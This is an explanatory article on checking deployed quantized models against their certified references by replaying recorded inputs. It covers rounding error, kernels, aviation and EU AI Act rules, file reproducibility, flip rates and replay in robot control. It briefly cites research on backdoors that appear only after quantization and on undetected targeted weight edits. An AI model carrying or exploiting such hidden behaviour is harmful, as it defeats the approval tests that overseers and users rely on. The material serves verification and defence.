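# Checking a deployed quantized model against its certified reference by replaying recorded inputs

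## What is compared, and why an approved model can change when it is deployed

Replay testing checks whether a machine-learning model in service still behaves like the version that passed its approval tests. An engineer records inputs, runs each of them through both versions and compares the outputs. The check is needed because the two versions are rarely the same program. A developer typically tests a neural network on the developer's own machines, in the format used for training, which stores each of the model's numbers in 32 or 16 bits. To serve the model faster and at lower cost, the operator then reduces those numbers to 8 bits or fewer and runs the model on different chips and software. These changes can alter the outputs even though the model has not been retrained and keeps the same name.

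There are three versions of the model to distinguish. The *certified model* is the exact model that went through the approval tests, in a stated numerical format and software setting. The *approved quantized build* is the lower-precision version that the developer ran in a trusted, recorded environment and accepted before deployment. The *production model* is the model as it answers real requests, with its actual hardware, software and load. People call all three "the model", and so they come to use a test report on the certified model as evidence about a production model that nobody tested.

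### What quantization does to a number

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A common 8-bit scheme picks a step size, called the scale, and replaces each number with the nearest whole number of steps. For example, if the scale is 0.02, a weight (one of the numbers a model learns in training) of 0.537 equals 26.85 steps. The scheme rounds this to 27, which is stored in the file. When the model runs, the software multiplies back to get 27 × 0.02 = 0.540, so the weight is 0.003 too large on every run.

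The stored integer is $q = \mathrm{round}(w/s)$ and the recovered weight is $\hat{w} = s \cdot q$, so the rounding error is at most half the scale, here 0.01. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so with a scale of 0.02 the recovered weight can range from −2.56 to 2.54, and the software clips anything beyond. A block of weights usually shares one scale, and the largest weight in the block sets it. If nothing in the block went above 0.635, the scale could be 0.005 and our weight would come back as 0.535, with a smaller error. One unusually large weight therefore makes the rounding coarser for the whole block. Many schemes also quantize the activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from each input, so the error also depends on the input.

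The last layer of a classifier or language model produces a *logit* for each possible class or next token (a word or piece of a word). A logit is a raw score that has not yet been converted to a probability. The *margin* is the gap between the highest logit and the second-highest. Thousands of small weight errors mostly cancel as they pass through the network, but not completely, so the logits shift slightly. Suppose the top two logits are 4.31 and 4.28. If the higher falls by 0.02 and the lower rises by 0.02, they become 4.29 and 4.30, and the top answer changes. With a margin of 3, the same shifts would not change the answer. In general, if no logit moves by more than ε, the top answer cannot change when the margin exceeds 2ε.

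### Differences that come from somewhere else

Anyone reading a replay result has to separate three causes of difference: quantization, a change of hardware or kernel, and nondeterminism. People expect quantization to cause differences, but the other two can cause them even when the weight files are bit-for-bit identical, so a matching file hash does not rule them out.

A *kernel* is the low-level routine that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a given chip. Two kernels for the same multiplication may add the same products in a different order, which can change the result because the computer rounds after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because −100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to −100,000,000. Kernels for quantized models can differ in more ways. One may convert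 the stored integers back to floating-point numbers before multiplying, while another may quantize the activations as well and multiply integers by integers.

The kernel is usually chosen by an *execution provider* (called a delegate in some frameworks), the software component that runs all or part of a model on a particular kind of hardware. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) describes the usual deployment framework as an interpreter that divides the work among the available accelerators at run time and gives little or no information about the allocation, so the operator may not know which provider ran which part of the model. The framework may also quantize some matrix multiplications on the fly for accelerators that need it. The model can then run at a lower precision than the file the operator approved.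 Gauffriau and his colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, consider these practices acceptable for mainstream applications but a blocking point for highly safety-critical ones.

Nondeterminism is variation between runs of the same build on the same machine with the same input. Even without a fault, parallel threads may finish in a different order and so change the order in which their partial sums are added, or a busy server may group requests into batches of a different size and so use a different kernel.

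Separating these three sources of difference matters because each calls for a different response. The developer measured and accepted the quantization error at approval. A new kernel or chip after approval introduces a difference that nobody has accepted, though it may be harmless. Nondeterminism remains even after the operator rolls everything back, and anyone who mistakes it for a regression will look for a change that never happened.

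Some changes are plain mistakes, which a replay ought to expose. Gauffriau and colleagues give an example from max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window of an image. To make the windows fit, the training framework Keras pads the image only at the right and bottom, while PyTorch, another framework, pads opposite sides equally. A correct conversion between them therefore needs a separate padding layer. A converter that omits it can shift the windows by a pixel, even with no loss of numerical precision.

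### What "certified" can mean

At many companies, "certified" means only that the model passed an internal release test. Aviation has gone further than most fields in addressing how a deployed model should relate to the tested one. Its draft standard, called ARP6983 by the standards body SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart EUROCAE, requires *semantics preservation*, which means that the target hardware must reproduce the trained model's behaviour.

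It is less settled how closely the implemented model must match the trained one. Gauffriau and colleagues took the requirement to mean that the implemented model must exactly reproduce what the model did in the training framework. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, regard the objectives as open to interpretation and propose a looser reading of their own, which is not in the text of the standard. Under their definition, the implemented model preserves the semantics if it still meets every accuracy requirement that the trained model met.

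Exact reproduction means that the outputs are bitwise identical. Valot and colleagues describe what an engineer must specify to achieve this. Besides the network's mathematical formula, the specification must fix the number format, including what happens on overflow (in 8-bit integers, 127 + 1 has no valid result). It must fix the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential. It must also fix how the computation maps onto the hardware. Some chips fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once where others round twice, and a compiler that runs out of registers moves intermediate results to memory, which can round them again. Reproducing all this would mean reverse-engineering one version of one training framework, and the framework will soon have a new version. The opposite approach is to repeat every approval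 test on the target hardware.

Approximate reproduction falls between the two. It allows the implemented model to differ from the trained model by up to a set budget. One of the models Valot and colleagues tested estimates the weight of an aircraft. Its mean absolute error against the true values was 0.053 and the designer's limit was 0.07, which left a budget of 0.017. If the implemented model never differs from the trained model by more than 0.017 on any test input, its own mean error cannot exceed 0.07, because the difference can add at most 0.017 to it. If the trained model's error had already been at the limit, the budget would have been zero and only an exact copy would have been acceptable. Each accuracy measure gives its own budget, and the smallest one applies. Here it came from R², the share of the variation in the data that the model explains. The model scored 0.841 against a required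 0.83, which allowed a difference of only 0.008.

Valot and colleagues then ran the estimator in several number formats on an Intel server, and in one format on an embedded PowerPC processor of a kind that might be used in flight. The table shows the largest difference from the trained 32-bit model across 4,288 test inputs.

| Number format | Platform | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
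| 64-bit floating point | server | 0.0000006 | yes |
| 32-bit floating point | server | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 32-bit floating point | embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | server | 0.003 | yes |
| bfloat16 | server | 0.02 | no |
| 16-bit integer | server | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | server | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit integer | server | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | server | 0.03 | no |

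Even the 32-bit versions did not match the 32-bit original exactly. Using 64 bits brought the copy hardly any closer, because the trained model has its own 32-bit rounding, which the copy also has to match. The number of bits alone is also a poor guide to how closely a copy will match. Bfloat16 and ordinary 16-bit floating point take the same space, but one failed where the other passed. Bfloat16 keeps 8 bits of precision instead of 11 and uses the other 3 bits for range.

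These results are for a small model with one numerical output and a tight limit, so they don't show that 8-bit language models must fail. The paper's verdicts on a second model, which computes aircraft loads, deserve less weight because two formats fail with a listed error of 0.01, which is below the stated bound of 0.015. The method generalizes better than the numbers. Valot and colleagues point out that comparing the trained and implemented models requires only the trained model's outputs and the permitted difference, not correct answers. Replay can therefore use production traffic, for which correct answers seldom exist. They also acknowledge that the largest difference on a test set is not a bound for all inputs, and that the test set may not be the right sample for this purpose.

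The standard is still a draft, so a supplier cannot yet claim conformity to a final version. In August 2025, the drafting committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target, with about 1,800 ballot comments still to work through. In October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change afterwards, in functions up to the middle of aviation's five assurance levels.

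In the meantime, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works from its own concept papers. Under this guidance, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the applicant must document every transformation between training and service and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the hardware or software platform changes, the applicant must analyse the impact, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The three authors add that the fidelity of the implemented model can be verified only in the integrated system, not on separate pieces of software or hardware. The American regulator, the FAA, has complained that the draft standard focuses more on development processes than on evaluating the deployed artefact. EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. As of September 2026, the agency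 had not yet answered the public comments on its first proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating that such a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4) (European Commission, *Article 43*), a system that has already been assessed must undergo a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if its current deployer keeps using it.

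Article 3(23), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the definition, is a little broader. It covers changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding by themselves.

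None of these provisions mentions quantization, and quantizing a model does not always count as a substantial modification. A provider who planned the 8-bit build from the start and included it in the initial assessment is in a different position from one who shrinks the model a year later to save money. In the second case, the answer depends largely on whether the change affects compliance. A replay against the certified model provides relevant evidence on that, but it does not decide the legal question. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, after an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

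### Why repeating the benchmark is not enough

Rerunning the approval benchmark on a quantized model is informative if the score falls, but much less so if the score stays the same, because the benchmark compares each version's answers with an answer key and not with the other version's answers.

Suppose the certified model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. The quantized build gets 40 of those wrong but gets 40 right that the certified model missed. Both score 80.0%, yet at least 80 answers have changed. There may be more, since changing one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the score. A *flip* occurs when two versions choose different top answers for the same input. The number of flips quantization causes is a separate measurement from the resulting loss of accuracy.

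Whether flips matter depends on the use. In a trivia quiz, gains and losses may fairly cancel. But suppose the 1,000 items are requests to a safety filter, and the quantized build allows 40 dangerous requests that the certified model blocked. Newly correct decisions on 40 other requests do not make up for this. The people who approved the filter looked at particular behaviour, perhaps on those same dangerous requests, and the quantized build no longer behaves that way.

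The looser aviation definition has the same gap when the model is a classifier. Valot and colleagues measure classification by the share of correct top answers, and they calculate how far the logits may move before that share could fall below its limit. With accuracy at 84% and a limit of 80%, up to four correct answers in every hundred could become wrong, and any number of wrong answers could change, yet the implemented model would still preserve the semantics under their definition. The cap on how far each output may move directly protects a regression model like the weight estimator, but in a classifier it protects only the answers whose top logit leads by a wide enough margin.

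A repeated benchmark can also miss faults because engineers usually run it on a test machine, with tidy inputs and no other traffic. A fault may appear only with a long input, a full batch or one particular group of servers, as with the serving faults that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Running the benchmark through the production service reproduces some of these conditions, but it still yields a single average. To find out which answers changed, an operator needs a record of the certified model's output for each input, as well as the score from the approval tests.

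## Choosing the reference, recording inputs and replaying them

To find out which answers changed, an operator first has to choose which two versions to compare. Running the same inputs through the certified model and the approved quantized build shows the effect of quantization. Running them through the approved quantized build and the production model shows the effect of deployment, which includes the chips, kernels, surrounding software and load. Comparing the certified model with the production model shows both effects combined.

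Users and regulators care most about the total difference, because the certificate describes the reference model and users get the deployed one. But an engineer cannot tell from the total what caused the difference. AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology*, a guide for customers who move models onto the company's neural processing units (NPUs, chips designed to run neural networks), gives an example in which accuracy on the NPU differs from that of the original 32-bit model by 3%. Quantization may have caused 2% and the chip 1%, or quantization 0.5% and the chip 2.5%. The first case calls for better quantization and the second for a check of the chip's configuration.

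AMD therefore uses two baselines. The engineer runs the original model on an ordinary processor or GPU and records its accuracy, then quantizes the model and measures it again on the same kind of machine. The customer decides in advance how much accuracy the model may lose at this step, depending on the application. Once the quantized model meets that limit, the engineer compiles it for the NPU and compares the result with the quantized baseline. AMD sets the tolerance for this second comparison at one percentage point, because the chip should be running a model that has already passed. A larger gap suggests a problem with the chip's configuration, the runtime software or the preprocessing.

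In AMD's case study, an engineer quantized the YOLOv8 object detector to 8 bits, and it missed nearly every object even on an ordinary processor. Rounding in the last processing steps had pushed its confidence scores below the detection threshold. Keeping those steps in 32 bits brought accuracy back to within one point of the original model's. On the NPU, accuracy fell out of tolerance again. The quantized model had worked on the ordinary processor, so the cause had to be in the move to the NPU, where the compiler had converted the 32-bit steps to bfloat16. If the engineer had only had the original model's score for comparison, they might well have gone back to adjusting the quantization.

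On AMD's recommended path, the compiler converts the model to bfloat16 and the engineer skips the middle baseline. AMD acknowledges that nobody can then separate the two causes. An engineer can build a bfloat16 version for the ordinary processor afterwards, but it has to convert numbers the same way the compiler does, or the baseline will test arithmetic that the chip never performs.

A more general weakness is that AMD compares accuracy scores, so gains and losses can cancel just as they do in a repeated benchmark. The same baselines work better when the engineer compares them output by output. For a numerical output $y$, such as one logit, the parts add up exactly:

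$$y_{\text{production}} - y_{\text{certified}} = (y_{\text{production}} - y_{\text{approved}}) + (y_{\text{approved}} - y_{\text{certified}})$$

The changes from quantization and deployment can have opposite signs. If quantization raises a logit by 0.3 and deployment lowers it by 0.3, the total change is zero. Flip counts do not simply add. If quantization flips 30 answers out of 1,000 and deployment flips 20, the certified and production models may disagree on as few as 10 answers or as many as 50. A small total can therefore hide two larger changes, and a later software update may remove only one of them.

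For routine monitoring, the approved quantized build is the natural reference. It should behave almost exactly like the production model, so even a small difference deserves attention. The approved build's own outputs can vary between runs, so the operator has to measure that variation first. The certified model is still needed at approval and whenever someone asks how much the service differs from the model that was tested.

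### Confirming the file

Before replaying anything, the operator should check that production has loaded the approved file by hashing the file on the server and comparing the result with the hash stored at approval. If the hashes differ, the operator is serving a different file and can investigate that first. If they match, the stored weights are the approved ones, and any remaining difference comes from how the system runs them or what it feeds them.

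This check requires an approved hash. Many operators download a file that someone else quantized, and its hash can only confirm that the download is intact. To find out whether the file came from the original model, they would have to quantize the original weights themselves and see whether the result matches it byte for byte.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often this is possible for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a weight file. For up to 148 of these, an outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration data. But no repository recorded the full environment in which the publisher had quantized the model, partly because GGUF has no field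 for it. An outsider could therefore verify none of the 198 from the record alone. Nineteen repository descriptions did include the llama.cpp release.

The missing information matters because the same recipe can produce different files. Liu and Tsai ran 16 quantization configurations ten times each on one machine with one copy of the program, and each configuration gave the same hash every time. They then quantized one model with the default settings on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor. The two computers produced different files for three of the four quantized formats.

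The difference arose because the ARM build fused multiplications with additions and the x86 build did not. For each small block of weights, llama.cpp searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two candidate scales are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and therefore the stored integers. The fourth format involves no such search. Turning fusion off with the compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off` made all four formats bitwise identical across the two machines. In the one case measured, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which is within the noise. As of September 2026, this setting was still not the default in llama.cpp.

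Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild published files. They chose four repositories that supplied source weights, calibration data and the llama.cpp release, and took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only the published description, they reproduced one of the eight files, an 8-bit one. The description gives a label such as "Q4_K_M", but for three of the models the publisher had stored some tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) in other formats, and no standard preset produces that mixture. When they supplied the format of each tensor and turned fusion off, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on the x86 machine and five on the ARM machine.

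The file that failed on both machines came from an older release, which compiles its quantization code for the processor it is built on. None of six configurations reproduced the file, and the best matched 170 of its 339 tensors. The other two failures on ARM were harmless. They occurred because the two processors store different codes for the same value in blocks where every weight is zero, which changes the hash without changing the model.

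Some quantization schemes also count rounding errors more heavily in the weights that matter most. The publisher estimates how much each weight matters by running the model over sample text and computing statistics. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The values were typically off by about 0.005%, but using them changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the statistics file itself, not just name the text.

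Given these results, a manifest, the signed list of everything that went into a quantized file, has to contain a hash of the source weights, the format of every tensor, a hash of the exact calibration file, the quantizer release, the processor architecture and the compiler settings, including fusion. It also needs the non-weight parts, such as the tokenizer and chat template. Anyone comparing files should hash the tensors separately from the metadata, because llama.cpp's quantizer can write a local file path into the metadata, which changes the hash of the whole file.

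Changing even one weight changes the hash of an exact rebuild. Without an exact rebuild, the checker has to distinguish deliberate edits from ordinary rounding differences, and will miss some edits. Liu and Tsai tested this by moving randomly chosen weights in a 4-bit model by one quantization step. When they knew which two environments they were comparing, they could reliably detect edits to 0.02% of the weights. When they had to allow for several possible environments, the figure rose to about 0.2%, or some two million of the model's 1.1 billion weights in that format. Deliberately placed edits are harder to catch. By changing one word's stored vector, they altered the model's next word on two of three test prompts without triggering any of their statistics. They therefore recommend exact rebuilding and use the statistics only to describe which edits could go undetected.

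Even an exact rebuild proves only that the file follows from its source. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that some hidden behaviour appears only after quantization, so the approval tests have to cover the quantized build itself.

### What to record

A replay repeats a computation, so the record must include everything that influenced it. The table lists the fields a typical service needs.

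| Field | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw input | The replay can repeat the preprocessing as well as the model |
| Preprocessed tensor (for text, the token numbers) | Separates a preprocessing fault from a fault in the model |
| Output, with the highest logits if available | Labels and text alone hide small shifts and the margin |
| Seed and sampling settings | A language model usually picks tokens at random, so identical models can write different text |
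| Prompt template | The service wraps the user's words in a template, and changing it changes every input |
| Model hash | Identifies the file that answered |
| Software versions | Updates to the runtime, driver or compiler can bring in new kernels |
| Resolved provider and chip | Shows which execution provider actually ran each part of the model |
| Batch size | The server may choose a different kernel for a different batch size |
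| Time and server | Links a difference to an update or to one group of machines |

AMD asks for much the same information with each validation run: the hardware, the runtime, framework and driver versions, the dataset and its preprocessing, the batch size, the image resolution, and the date.

The replay should start from the raw input. If an engineer feeds the reference the tensor that production prepared, any mistake in the preparation goes into both models and their outputs will still agree. If the models disagree on the raw input, the engineer can then run both from the recorded tensor. If they now agree, the fault is in the preprocessing.

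Configuration files are a poor source for these fields because they show what someone intended to run. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake of their own in *VLAQuantBench*, a benchmark of quantized models that control robots. They had configured a model to round its activations, but the rounding code was missing from one part of the model, so that part had only its weights quantized. This made the model look far more tolerant of quantization than it was. Counting the quantized layers would not have exposed the mistake, because the weights in those layers were quantized. The resolved provider also belongs in the record, because a service can request one accelerator and silently fall back to another.

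An operator can test whether a record is complete by replaying it on the same build and machine that produced it. Xu and colleagues did this with their full-precision robot model, using the recorded images and random seeds, and the model reproduced the recorded actions exactly. If the replayed outputs differ from the recorded ones, either the record lacks something or the system is nondeterministic, and the operator needs to know which before comparing anything else.

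### Logging and playback in ML-EXray

In *ML-EXRAY*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) describe an early design for this kind of check that is still useful. Their tool, ML-EXray, is for models that run on phones and other small devices. They built it because accurate trained models often lost more than ten points of accuracy on the device, and developers could take weeks or months to find out why.

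The developer adds a few lines of code to the app before and after the call that runs the model. The tool then logs the inputs and outputs of the model and of any function the developer marks, such as one that resizes camera images. It also logs running time and memory use, and can log sensor readings such as the phone's orientation, since a phone held sideways produces a rotated image. A more detailed mode logs the input, output and running time of every layer.

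The developer then runs the same data through a reference pipeline on a workstation. Qiu and colleagues adapted their reference pipelines from the code that trained each model. An app developer who writes a reference from scratch may repeat the mistake already in the app, because the training team never passed on how it prepared the images. The possible comparisons depend on which versions of the model the developer has. Comparing the original model with the quantized one tests the conversion. To test the kernels, the developer can run the same quantized model with a slow, simple set of kernels and with the fast set used in production.

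The comparison has three stages. The tool first compares the accuracy of the two pipelines. If the device scores lower, it compares the outputs layer by layer, using the root-mean-square difference between the device's output $e$ and the reference's output $r$, divided by the range of the output:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - r_i)^2}}{\max_i e_i - \min_i e_i}$$

Dividing by the range makes layers with large and small outputs comparable. A sudden jump at one layer suggests that the fault starts there. The tool then runs assertions, which are short tests for particular mistakes. One assertion checks whether two preprocessed images differ and, if they do, swaps the red and blue channels in one. If the images then match, the app has its colour channels in the wrong order.

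Qiu and colleagues introduced such mistakes into image classifiers one at a time and measured the damage each did. None of the mistakes causes an error message.

| Mistake in the app | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3 |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19 |
| Wrong range for pixel values | up to about 20 |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39 |

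They also found two faults in the quantized kernels of TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for running models on devices. A quantized version of the image classifier MobileNet v2 worked normally with the simple kernels, and the normalized difference stayed below 10% at every layer. With the fast kernels its output was useless, and the difference jumped at the second layer, a depthwise convolution. MobileNet v3 failed even with the simple kernels, and the difference peaked at the average-pooling layers. Accuracy was 0% in both failures, so accuracy alone could not identify the faulty layers.

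Basic logging adds little overhead. It added at most 3 milliseconds per image, which is about 15% when the model runs on the phone's graphics processor and about 2% when it runs on the main processor. It used about 4 MB of memory and less than half a kilobyte of storage per image. Logging every layer took between 14 seconds and almost two minutes, depending on the model, and produced between 44 and 478 MB. The simple kernels are also slow, taking about 22 seconds for an image that the fast ones process in a tenth of a second. It therefore seems sensible to keep a light record of live traffic and make the detailed log only for a few inputs that the operator replays offline.

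A replay check of a deployed model against an approved one should first compare the outputs for each input. ML-EXray instead checks accuracy first and examines the model's internals only if accuracy has dropped, but accuracy can stay the same while the computation changes. Qiu and colleagues saw this themselves when they converted movie reviews to lower case before giving them to a sentiment classifier. The internal representation of the text changed drastically, but the accuracy was exactly the same.

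### Two directions of replay

The operator can compare the production model with its reference either by rerunning past user requests on the reference or by sending stored inputs to production as new requests.

Only recomputation checks the answers that users received. If one server in fifty had a faulty driver on Tuesday, about 2% of Tuesday's records will come from that server, and a large enough sample will include some of them even if someone replaced the driver on Wednesday. Recomputation can run later on other machines, so it puts no load on the service. The operator can also run each request through the certified model, which gives all three comparisons for the same input.

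Sending inputs to production is easier to organize and requires no user data. The operator computes the reference answers once and can reuse the same inputs every week, so changes in what users ask cannot affect the results. This method is also often the only option for an outside auditor or a customer, who can send requests but cannot see the logs.

The deployed service may not handle replayed inputs the way it handles ordinary requests. A fault that affected users on Tuesday may be gone when the inputs are replayed on Friday. A cache may return last week's answer without running the model. If the test runs at night, the batches may be smaller than usual, and if it uses a special account, its requests may go to a separate group of servers. A dishonest supplier could also recognize the test inputs and send them to the approved build while giving everyone else a cheaper one. An auditor can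 make this harder by using ordinary accounts, spreading the requests over the day and replacing the inputs often, but cannot rule it out.

Recomputation depends on the log instead. If the service writes the log before a final filter changes the answer, the log does not contain what the user saw. An outside reviewer also has to trust that the operator recorded the answers faithfully and left none out. The reviewer can test this by sending some requests from ordinary accounts, keeping the answers, and later checking that the same requests and answers appear in the operator's log. If they do, the reviewer has more reason to trust the results recomputed from the rest of the log.

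Two runs with random sampling will usually produce different text even when nothing is wrong. Instead of generating a new answer, the reference can score the recorded one token by token, through teacher forcing.

### Which inputs to replay

To estimate how often production differs from its reference, the operator needs a random sample of real traffic. Every request should have the same chance of selection, including very long ones and those that arrive at the busiest hour. The required sample size depends on the alarm threshold. But a random sample contains few of the inputs whose outputs are most likely to flip. If one request in a thousand is in a certain language, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two such requests.

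The operator can therefore keep a second set of inputs, chosen for sensitivity. It should include inputs with a small margin, because these are the first to flip under a small disturbance. If deployment moves no logit by more than 0.1, only inputs with a margin of 0.2 or less can flip. The operator should measure the margins on the approved build and choose the inputs before seeing any production results. The set should also cover rare cases where a mistake would be serious, such as the dangerous requests that a safety filter has to block.

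A search program can also generate inputs on which two versions of a model disagree. Existing test sets contain few such inputs. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 9, 5 and 62 disagreements between three image classifiers and their 8-bit versions, on 10,000 test images for each model.

DFLARE, a program by Tian and colleagues, starts from an image on which an original model and its compressed version agree, and alters it step by step until they disagree. It needs only the output probabilities, so it also works on a phone or a closed system. At each step it favours alterations that have increased the difference between the two outputs or produced new outputs. In tests on 21 pairs of original and compressed models, some compressed by methods other than quantization, it found a disagreement from every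 starting image, using an average of 25 queries and half a second of computing. DiffChaser, an older program, needed more than 3,600 queries on average.

If an altered image is too unrealistic, a disagreement about it hardly matters. *DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows only distortions that could occur in practice. It imitates the kinds of disturbance found in aerial images that record more than a hundred wavelengths of light, and it discards any image whose distortion exceeds a fixed limit. For one network that classifies farmland, the 32-bit and 8-bit versions agreed on every input in the original test data but disagreed on 132 randomly distorted copies.

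The same experiments show why the results of a search are not a failure rate. Haj Yahmed and colleagues report the share of generated images on which the two versions disagree. For the same network, with both versions unchanged, the share on images of an Italian university campus was about 1% when they chose the distortions at random and 24% when a search algorithm chose them. Similarly, DFLARE's success from every starting image shows that a disagreement lies close to each of them, but it doesn't measure how often a user will meet one.

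The operator should report and track each group's flip rate separately, and never pool the groups into one rate. Suppose a random sample of 10,000 requests contains 20 flips, a set of 1,000 low-margin inputs contains 150, and 500 generated inputs contain 400. The rate in real traffic is about 0.2%, but pooling all 11,500 inputs gives 5.0%, which doesn't reflect what users experience. If the operator then doubles the number of generated inputs and finds twice as many flips among them, the pooled rate rises to 8.1%, although the service hasn't changed. The random sample already contains low-margin and rare requests in their natural proportion, so the operator doesn't need to add any to it.

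### Privacy and retention

Recorded requests contain whatever users typed or photographed, including medical details, passwords and other people's names. The safest way to limit the amount of private data kept is to sample requests before storing them, so that the service never keeps most of them. Access to the stored requests should be more restricted than access to ordinary server logs.

Removing personal details before storage breaks the replay. If the operator replaces a name with "[NAME]", the reference gets different tokens from the ones the production model processed, and a difference in the output may come from the replacement. It is better for the operator to run the reference on the original input within hours or days, keep the size of the difference, the margin and the technical fields, and then delete the text. Storing a hash instead of the input doesn't work, because the operator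 can't replay a hash and anyone can guess a short input by hashing likely candidates. Preprocessed tensors need the same protection as the raw data, because some, such as token IDs, convert directly back into text.

The retention period has to fit the check's schedule. If the check runs weekly and the service deletes inputs after three days, an engineer who gets an alarm has nothing left to examine. One solution is to keep inputs a little longer when the two models' outputs differed on them, for a stated period and with the users' permission where the law requires it. The operator should build any permanent test set from written, licensed or volunteered inputs. A set made of users' requests shrinks whenever someone asks for their data to be deleted, and its results then stop being comparable from month to month.

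### Systems that act in a loop

Unlike the inputs discussed so far, a robot's inputs depend on the model's earlier answers, because each movement changes what the camera records next. A replay can still hold the inputs fixed, and Xu and colleagues give a clear example of what one learns from this.

A full-precision model called π0.5 controlled a simulated robot arm through 20 successful runs covering ten tasks, and planned its next movements at 219 points in those runs. Quantized versions then received the same images, joint positions, instructions and random noise at each point, and their planned movements were compared with the full-precision model's. Separately, each version controlled the robot itself for 200 attempts. The table shows results for 4-bit weights and activations, with different sets of layers quantized in the part of the model that plans movements.

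| Layers quantized | Average error in replayed actions | Tasks completed when in control |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 99.0% |
| 72 | 0.012 | 98.0% |
| 36 | 0.037 | 93.5% |
| 131 | 0.089 | 78.5% |
| all 167 | 0.089 | 70.5% |
| 108 | 0.125 | 1.5% |
| 162 | 0.129 | 26.5% |
| 126 | 0.138 | 7.0% |

Replay helped to explain the strange result that quantizing all 167 layers worked far better than quantizing only 126. The difference could have come from the way the robot's mistakes accumulate, but the replay involved no accumulation and showed the same pattern. At 217 of the 219 points, the planned movements were closer to the original model's with 167 layers quantized than with 126. The difference was therefore already present in the model's output before the robot moved. The poor performance with 126 quantized layers also depended on the quantization method, since a version calibrated on two recorded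 runs completed 99% of its tasks.

Replay can also detect differences that task results are too coarse to show. Two 4-bit versions of another robot model, each quantized with a different method, completed 98% and 99% of the tasks, which is no meaningful difference. On one replayed run, the second version's actions were about 30% closer to the original model's.

The lower rows of the table show that a smaller replay error does not guarantee better task performance. The version with 108 quantized layers had a slightly smaller error than the one with 162, yet it completed 1.5% of its tasks against 26.5%. An average error does not show whether the individual errors are in random directions or consistently in the same direction. In the 108-layer version, the gripper command was off in one direction on average, though Xu and colleagues did not establish that this caused the failures. An action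 that differs from the reference can also be harmless, since a robot can pick up a bowl in more than one way.

The recorded inputs also limit what replay can test, because they all come from runs in which the full-precision model succeeded. If a quantized model lets the bowl slip, its next image will show a bowl on the floor, and no recording contains that image. Replay gives the model the next input from the successful run instead, so it never tests whether the model can recover. A language model that uses tools has the same problem, because a different command at step three leads to a different result at step four. For such systems, replay can show whether the model's decisions have changed, but an operator has to run the deployed version on whole tasks to find out whether it still succeeds.

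## How much an approved model differs from itself

An approved build can give different outputs for the same recorded input, even on the same machine. The operator has to know how often this happens before interpreting a difference between production and its reference. *Baseline variation* means the differences in output when an engineer replays the same recorded inputs through one approved configuration twice, or through two approved configurations.

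People use the word "deterministic" for three different properties. A system is *repeatable* if it gives the same output each time it processes the same group of requests on the same machine. It is *batch-invariant* if its output for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Two configurations *agree* if they give the same output despite using different chips, a different number of chips or different kernels. A server can be repeatable without having either of the other two properties, so a supplier who promises determinism should say which property they mean.

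### Why the order of addition matters

In the earlier example, 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gave 0 instead of 1 because the computer rounded the 1 away. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, so near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart.

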